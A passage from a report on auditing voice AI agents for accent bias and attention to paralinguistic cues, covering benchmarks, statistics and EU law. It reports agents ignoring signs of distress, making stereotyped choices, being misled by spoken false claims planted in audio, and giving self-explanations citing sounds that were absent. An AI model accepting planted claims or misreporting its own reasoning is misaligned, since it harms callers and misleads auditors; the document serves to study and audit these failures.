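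listeners in each group, or 124 in total. That is far more than the 15 in the tests of L-MAC and Listen to Interpret. Comparing several pairs of groups would require more people, and applying the result to other kinds of call would require more varied recordings.

A low score for the second group could mean that the excerpts were wrong or that the listeners didn't understand them. To find out which, the auditor could add a fifth group that is told in plain words that the agent reacts to hum, and ask the second group to describe what they heard. If the fifth group predicts well and the second group reports hearing only accented vowels, the explanation method selected the wrong sound. If the second group reports a hum but doesn't use it in its predictions, the excerpts were correct and the listeners needed help interpreting them.

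## Auditing voice agents by their behaviour

Most auditors can't inspect a voice agent's internals, but they can call it as often as they like and test whether a property of the caller's voice changes the agent's behaviour. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor keeps the caller's words fixed, changes one property of the voice or the background sound, and compares the agent's responses.

A different accent should normally make no difference to a voice agent's response, but a child's voice or audible fear may call for a different one. An audit has to test both kinds of property, because an agent that reacted only to the words would pass every accent test but would also place a bet for a child who asked.

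### An invented example

Suppose an auditor writes 200 requests to a bank's voice agent and records each one in accent A and accent B. A reviewer who sees only the text of the replies marks each reply as helpful or vague. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Accent B: helpful | Accent B: vague |
|---|---|---|
| Accent A: helpful | 150 | 24 |
| Accent A: vague | 10 | 16 |

The agent was helpful in 174 calls in accent A (87%) and 160 calls in accent B (80%). For 166 requests the result was the same in both accents, so they don't favor either one. The evidence lies in the 34 discordant pairs, in which only one of the two calls got a helpful reply. If accent made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favor A or B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would then be

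$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{10}\binom{34}{k}\frac{1}{2^{34}} \approx 0.024$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the two percentages as coming from unrelated requests would give a *p* of about 0.06. Pairing makes the audit more sensitive because some requests are hard to answer in any accent.

Some discordant pairs arise by chance, since an agent may word its answer differently each time. The auditor can estimate how many by playing the accent A recordings twice. These chance differences should favor each accent about equally often, so they add noise but do not explain a lopsided split.

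A more serious problem is that the study by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues has only one speaker per accent, so its test can't separate the accent from the speaker. A better design has, say, eight speakers per accent, matched in pairs by age and gender, and counts each pair as one observation. If the speaker with accent B gets worse service in all eight pairs, *p* is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. If this happens in only seven pairs, *p* rises to 0.07, however many requests each person reads.

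*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) applied a speaker-level test to two production agents, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. GPT-Realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken questions correctly for General American speakers and 88.1% for speakers with a Mandarin accent, so its error rate was nearly twice as high for the second group. Gemini's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 89.8%. Chance would produce gaps this large less than once in 1,000 times. The figures don't show whether the agents misheard the words or understood them and answered less well.

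### What a synthetic voice changes besides the accent

Few people can speak convincingly in two accents, so auditors mostly use speech synthesis or voice conversion. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech systems, warns that current methods inevitably alter other acoustic properties, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a difference. A 24-to-10 split could arise, for example, because the synthesizer spoke one accent more slowly or produced more artifacts in an accent that was rare in its training data.

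Quality checks can introduce bias. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discarded every synthetic clip in which a recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but at most 5.3% of those in any variety of Chinese. The remaining clips are those that a recognizer handles well, so the results may understate how differently models treat people with strong accents.

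The same researchers had three adults record some of the scripts and repeated the tests with those recordings. For emotion, background sounds and privacy, average scores differed from those for synthetic speech by at most 3.2 percentage points. This is reassuring for those properties, but the human recordings did not cover accents or children's voices.

An auditor can add a control by converting each recording to the voice of another speaker with the same accent. If the converted calls also get vaguer answers, the conversion or the change of speaker is probably responsible. Measuring the loudness and speaking rate of both versions helps rule out simpler causes.

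### Agents that follow the words

Several audits in 2026 changed something in the sound that should have changed the response. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four production speech-to-speech systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in three roles:

- As an emergency dispatcher, the system called back someone who insisted that nothing was wrong, either calmly or while crying.
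- As a bank officer, it checked an $8,400 transfer with a caller who sounded calm or frightened.
- As a recruiter, it spoke to a volunteer who agreed to help either sincerely or with obvious sarcasm.

In all five runs per condition, every system ended the call with the crying person and enrolled the sarcastic volunteer. Together, the systems approved 19 of the 20 transfers by frightened callers. They behaved almost identically, but three scripts are a narrow basis for a general claim.

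*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) presents VoxParity, a broader test of 28 systems in 183 scenarios from 14 sectors. Most scenarios rest on a written rule or established practice. In one, a customer agrees to have their utility service disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the rules require the company to put the disconnection on hold. Each agent chooses an action from a menu, so software can check the choice without a human or model judge. When the sound was a reason to protect the caller, the systems still carried out the routine request 41% of the time. They overreacted in 12% of comparable calls without such a sound.

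An agent can choose the right action without using the sound at all, so VoxParity includes a words-only null test. Each system receives every call once as a recording and once as an exact transcript. A cascade, in which a text model reads Whisper's transcript, does the same. If *A* is the average score with audio and *T* the average score with text, the result is

$$D=(A_{\text{agent}}-T_{\text{agent}})-(A_{\text{cascade}}-T_{\text{cascade}})$$

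The second bracket removes the effect of transcription errors. For example, if an agent scores 0.50 with audio and 0.34 with text, and the cascade scores 0.35 and 0.34, *D* is 0.15. An agent passes if *D* is reliably above zero. Of the 23 systems that could also take text, 11 passed, including only one of the seven production real-time agents.

A pass shows that hearing the call improved the agent's actions, but an agent can fail even when the sound affects what it does. For example, if the sound makes an agent right in ten calls and wrong in ten others, *D* is still zero. An auditor who suspects accent bias should therefore compare the responses directly, as in the invented example.

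Models can also react to a voice when they should not. In one of VoxSafeBench's fairness tests, two speakers with identical qualifications read the same script, and the model says which of them is more suitable for a job. The only fair answer is that they are equal or that there is no basis for choosing. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash's unfair choices leaned significantly towards social stereotypes in all five comparisons, including accent and gender. On average, models gave a fair answer only 2.8% of the time. This rose to 14.3% when the prompt offered a neutral option, so some of the unfairness came from forcing a choice.

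### Not heard, ignored or replaced by a shortcut

These audits show what an agent does, but not why. An agent that ends the call with a crying person may have failed to detect the crying, or may have detected it but not used it in the decision. It may also have relied on an easier cue, such as the caller's reassuring words. These failures need different fixes, since improving detection won't help an agent that already detects the crying.

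Two more tests can narrow this down without access to the model's internals. The auditor can ask the model directly about the cue, for example whether the speaker is a child or an adult. The auditor can also give the model the words as text, with a written note such as "The speaker is a child." Wang and colleagues ran both tests for VoxSafeBench. In the table, a safe response acknowledges the cue and then warns the user, redirects the request or declines to answer.

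| Cue | Gemini-3-Pro identified it when asked | Safe response to the recording | Safe response to the written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Child in the background | 84.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Angry voice | 64.3% | 16.3% | 32.0% |

The model could usually identify a child's voice, and it usually responded safely when the written note said the speaker was a child, but it often failed to do so when it only heard the voice. For anger, even the written note led to a safe response only 32% of the time, so better detection alone would not be enough.

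The recordings came with a general reminder that the voice and background might matter, so these results may be better than in ordinary use. In *ParaBridge*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that such a reminder raised the average rate of safe responses from 14.6% to 29.0% in a version of Qwen3-Omni. They then trained the model to behave as though it had the reminder when it didn't, and the rate reached 40.3%. A general reminder doesn't reveal which cue is present, so the recordings must already have supplied usable information about the cues.

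VoxParity also suggests that voice agents' main weakness is deciding how to act on what they hear. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise the scores of the four leading systems by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, while perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. When these systems correctly identified panic or another sign of acute alarm, they still carried out the routine request in 6% of calls. The figure was 52% when they correctly identified quieter states, such as confusion or resignation. They acted on emotion mainly when their instructions contained the relevant rule, so a company could try stating its rules explicitly. These analyses are exploratory, and nearly all recordings use a single synthetic voice.

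Direct questions have weaknesses too. They draw attention to the cue, so a model may detect it when asked even if it did not extract it during the call. A model may also answer yes to every question. Bartelds and colleagues asked each system whether the caller sounded frightened, 20 times for the frightened caller and 20 times for the calm one. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash answered yes all 40 times, so it would have seemed to hear fear perfectly if they had tested only the frightened recording. The other three systems distinguished the two versions much better, even though they had ignored the fear when approving transfers.

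A cue such as a caller's accent may influence a voice agent even if the agent answers wrongly when asked about it directly. When Bartelds and colleagues had five accented voices read passages about other countries, GPT-Realtime-2 usually named an accent from the country in the passage. It got at most one of 15 answers right for each voice, but it could still give callers with these accents worse service.

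### Separating hearing from judgment

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, applied a similar analysis to models that judge other voice agents. Each test item has two recordings of the same sentence, spoken with different emotions, and a reply suited to each. In the ordinary test, the judge hears one recording and picks the better reply. In an easier version, it hears both and matches each to its reply. Guessing would be right half the time in either test.

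Gemini-3-Pro scored 91.0% with both recordings and 65.3% with one. Most models from other companies scored close to 50% on both tests. Two recordings contain more evidence than one, so a somewhat higher score with both is normal. Standard signal-detection theory predicts that a judge with a noisy but unbiased impression of each recording, who scored 65.3% with one, would score about 71% with both. Something else must explain most of the remaining 20 points.

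The judge may be biased towards one reply, perhaps the more sympathetic one. With a single recording, this bias can outweigh the emotion in the voice. When the judge has to use each reply once, the bias cancels out. The bias towards "statement" in *Represented but Ignored* could hide information about intonation in the same way.

Miller and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. In one test they asked the judge to name the emotion, and in another they stated the emotion in writing and asked the judge to pick the better reply. Of the items on which Gemini-3-Pro passed both tests, it still failed the ordinary test on 26%. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. Five human annotators scored between 62% and 100% on the same task, so not every item was clear to people either.

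The more realistic conversations were harder for the models. In these, a user became frustrated partway through, and the right reply depended on when. Given a single recording, the best model scored 54.5%, while annotators scored 88% to 92%. So an agent that reacts correctly to emotion in a single sentence may still respond to the wrong event in a longer call.

### Spoken claims as a shortcut

A model may also rely on what a voice in the recording says about a sound instead of on the sound itself. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with questions about sounds that were absent from a recording. Some typed questions asked neutrally whether the sound was present, and others assumed that it was, for example by asking how many times a cow moos. In other tests, a synthetic voice at the start of the recording claimed that the sound was present.

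The researchers conclude that false claims are substantially more effective in audio than in text. When the false sound was unrelated to the scene, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted it in 1.9% of cases after a neutral typed question. The results table lists 58.5% for cases where a voice had made the false claim and the model was then asked to describe the recording.

This comparison is uneven because the neutral typed question contains no false claim. When the typed question took the sound for granted, Audio Flamingo 3 accepted the false claim in 87.1% of cases. The effect of a spoken claim is clearer when both conditions use this kind of typed question. Adding the spoken claim then increased errors in 10 of 12 comparisons, for example from 59.7% to 67.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and reduced them in the other two. Spoken false claims often mislead models, but these results don't show that they generally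 do so far more than typed ones.

An agent's report of a sound is therefore weak evidence for an auditor if anyone on the call has mentioned that sound. A caller who apologizes for background noise may lead the agent to report noise on a clear line.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

A voice agent's explanation of its own behaviour can be false. After naming the wrong accent, GPT-Realtime-2 supported its answer with acoustic features that were not in the recording. The explanation matched the text of the passage and would have convinced anyone who didn't listen to the recording.

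In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that rate speech quality, five of which also give written reasons. They changed one property at a time, such as loudness or emotion, and checked whether the reasons mentioned it. The reasons rarely named the property that had changed the rating and instead repeated a few general terms across very different recordings.

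The study also matters to auditors who use such models to rate an agent's spoken replies. When the same five models compared pairs of recordings, all of them preferred a version that was 6 dB louder but otherwise identical. Human listeners did so slightly more often, so replacing the model with people would not remove this bias. With a cheerful voice, people and models disagreed. People tended to prefer the neutral version, with a preference score of 0.41 for the cheerful one, while the models' average was 0.53. (A score of 0.5 means no preference.)

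The way an auditor presents the material can create further shortcuts. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six models recordings with descriptions containing a wrong emotion label. Five of the models then identified the emotion correctly at most 10% of the time. A wrong language label had little effect on the four models that could reliably recognize the language by ear. Models seem most likely to copy a label when they can't check it against the sound.

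Park and colleagues also joined two recordings and asked models which was better. Qwen3-Omni-Thinking chose the same position every time, even after the recordings were swapped, so it was right exactly half the time. That score could look as if the model was comparing the recordings but doing it poorly. Gemini-3-Flash mostly chose the same recording in both orders when one was clean and the other noisy, but was less consistent when they differed in naturalness.

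Auditors can avoid much of this by giving the judge only the text of the replies when they are assessing only wording. If the judge has to listen, auditors should make the recordings equally loud, present each pair in both orders and leave out accent and emotion labels. VoxParity avoids the problem altogether for agents that take actions, since software can check whether an agent approved a transfer.

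### What an outside auditor can still do

An outside audit can't directly observe whether a model used a cue, and the explanation that could settle the question depends on the agent's design. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a mix of the two usual designs, in which a voice model listens and speaks continuously but can delegate complex work to other models.

| Design | What the behavior leaves open | What could answer it |
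|---|---|---|
| Recognizer, language model and synthesizer in a chain | Which sound changed the transcript | Both transcripts, then removal tests on the recognizer |
| Single speech-to-speech model | Whether the model registered the cue and whether that affected the reply | Activation patching between calls that differ only in the cue |
| Voice model that delegates to another model | Whether the cue was lost before or after the handover | A record of what the voice model passed on, then patching inside the voice model |

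Without access to any of these, an auditor can work through five steps:

1. Play each recording several times to see how much the replies vary by chance.
2. Submit the exact words as text, if the agent accepts it. If the reply matches the one to the recording, the agent may have used only the words.
3. Add a written description of the cue. If the reply improves, the agent can respond properly once it has the information.
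4. Ask about the cue directly, using both versions of the recording.
5. Keep the cue and change other properties, such as loudness, speaking rate or line noise, to look for a shortcut.

If the agent can't tell the two versions apart when asked but responds well to the written description, it probably didn't detect the cue. If it can do both but still responds to the two calls in the same way, it probably detected the cue but didn't use it. If its reply changes with the loudness but not with the emotion, it was using loudness as a shortcut. These are inferences from behavior, because a model may process the same recording differently when asked a different question.

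Making a detailed saliency map is usually impractical. The patch-blanking method of Fucci and colleagues runs a model 20,000 times per recording, which would take about 28 hours at five seconds per call. It also needs next-token probabilities, which many agents don't provide. An auditor can instead silence a few longer stretches of the recording, several times each.

The auditor should also keep the audio, since a transcript omits the evidence at issue. In VoxParity, Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background events. Someone who later read the transcript of the disconnection call would find nothing wrong with the agent's decision. The auditor should keep the audio as the agent received it, after any compression by the phone network, because listeners may not notice every sound that can steer a model. The auditor should note the model version and instructions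 so that others can repeat the test.

### What developers publish

OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, its first model to handle speech directly, included a simple counterfactual audit. OpenAI asked the model standard test questions in 27 human voices from many countries and compared the results with those for its own synthetic voices. It reported slightly but not significantly lower accuracy for the human voices. The card also covered attempts to identify people by voice and unfounded guesses about a speaker's traits.

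The GPT-Live card of July 2026 focuses on harmful content. In tests using difficult requests in synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for safe handling of illicit behavior, compared with 0.63 for the previous voice model. Its score for self-harm was 0.98, up from 0.72. On difficult requests from real users, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but the difference was not statistically significant.

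Most of these scores concern requests whose words already signal the risk. The card gives no results by accent, gender or age. OpenAI lists childlike voices, speaker identification and altered audio among the subjects testers explored, but gives no figures for them. For the real requests, the card describes transcribing the audio, generating a response and scoring it. If the model answered the transcript rather than the audio, that test could not detect any effect of the voice.

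Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live describes a range of evaluations and red teaming, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* gives more specific limitations for its live translation system, which can struggle to detect the language when a speaker has a non-native accent and may let some background noise through its filter. An auditor could follow up by testing whether callers with non-native accents get answers in the wrong language.

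The GPT-Live card contains no interpretability evidence, and none of the 2026 audits described above uses such evidence to judge a production voice agent. The nearest example is the study of false claims, in which Seth and colleagues measured attention inside Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model. The model attended less to the audio when a question presupposed a sound that wasn't there. This fits their explanation of the errors, but they didn't test whether changing the attention improved the answers.

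### What European law requires

Whether a voice agent reacts to emotion also matters legally in the European Union. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the voice. The Act bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a company generally may not use such a system to monitor its call-center staff.

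The Act does not ban the use of emotion recognition on customers as such, but it lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses and requires whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. Providers must also make sure callers know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio in a machine-readable way. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these transparency duties.

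A bank could therefore face two demands at once. Fraud guidance may call for extra checks when a caller sounds frightened, but an agent that infers fear to make those checks may count as an emotion recognition system. According to the Act's recitals, detecting a raised voice or a whisper does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An outside audit can show that a frightened voice changes the agent's decision, but it can't easily show whether the agent inferred fear or reacted to a whisper. To find out, the auditor would need the developer's help or access to the model's internal states.
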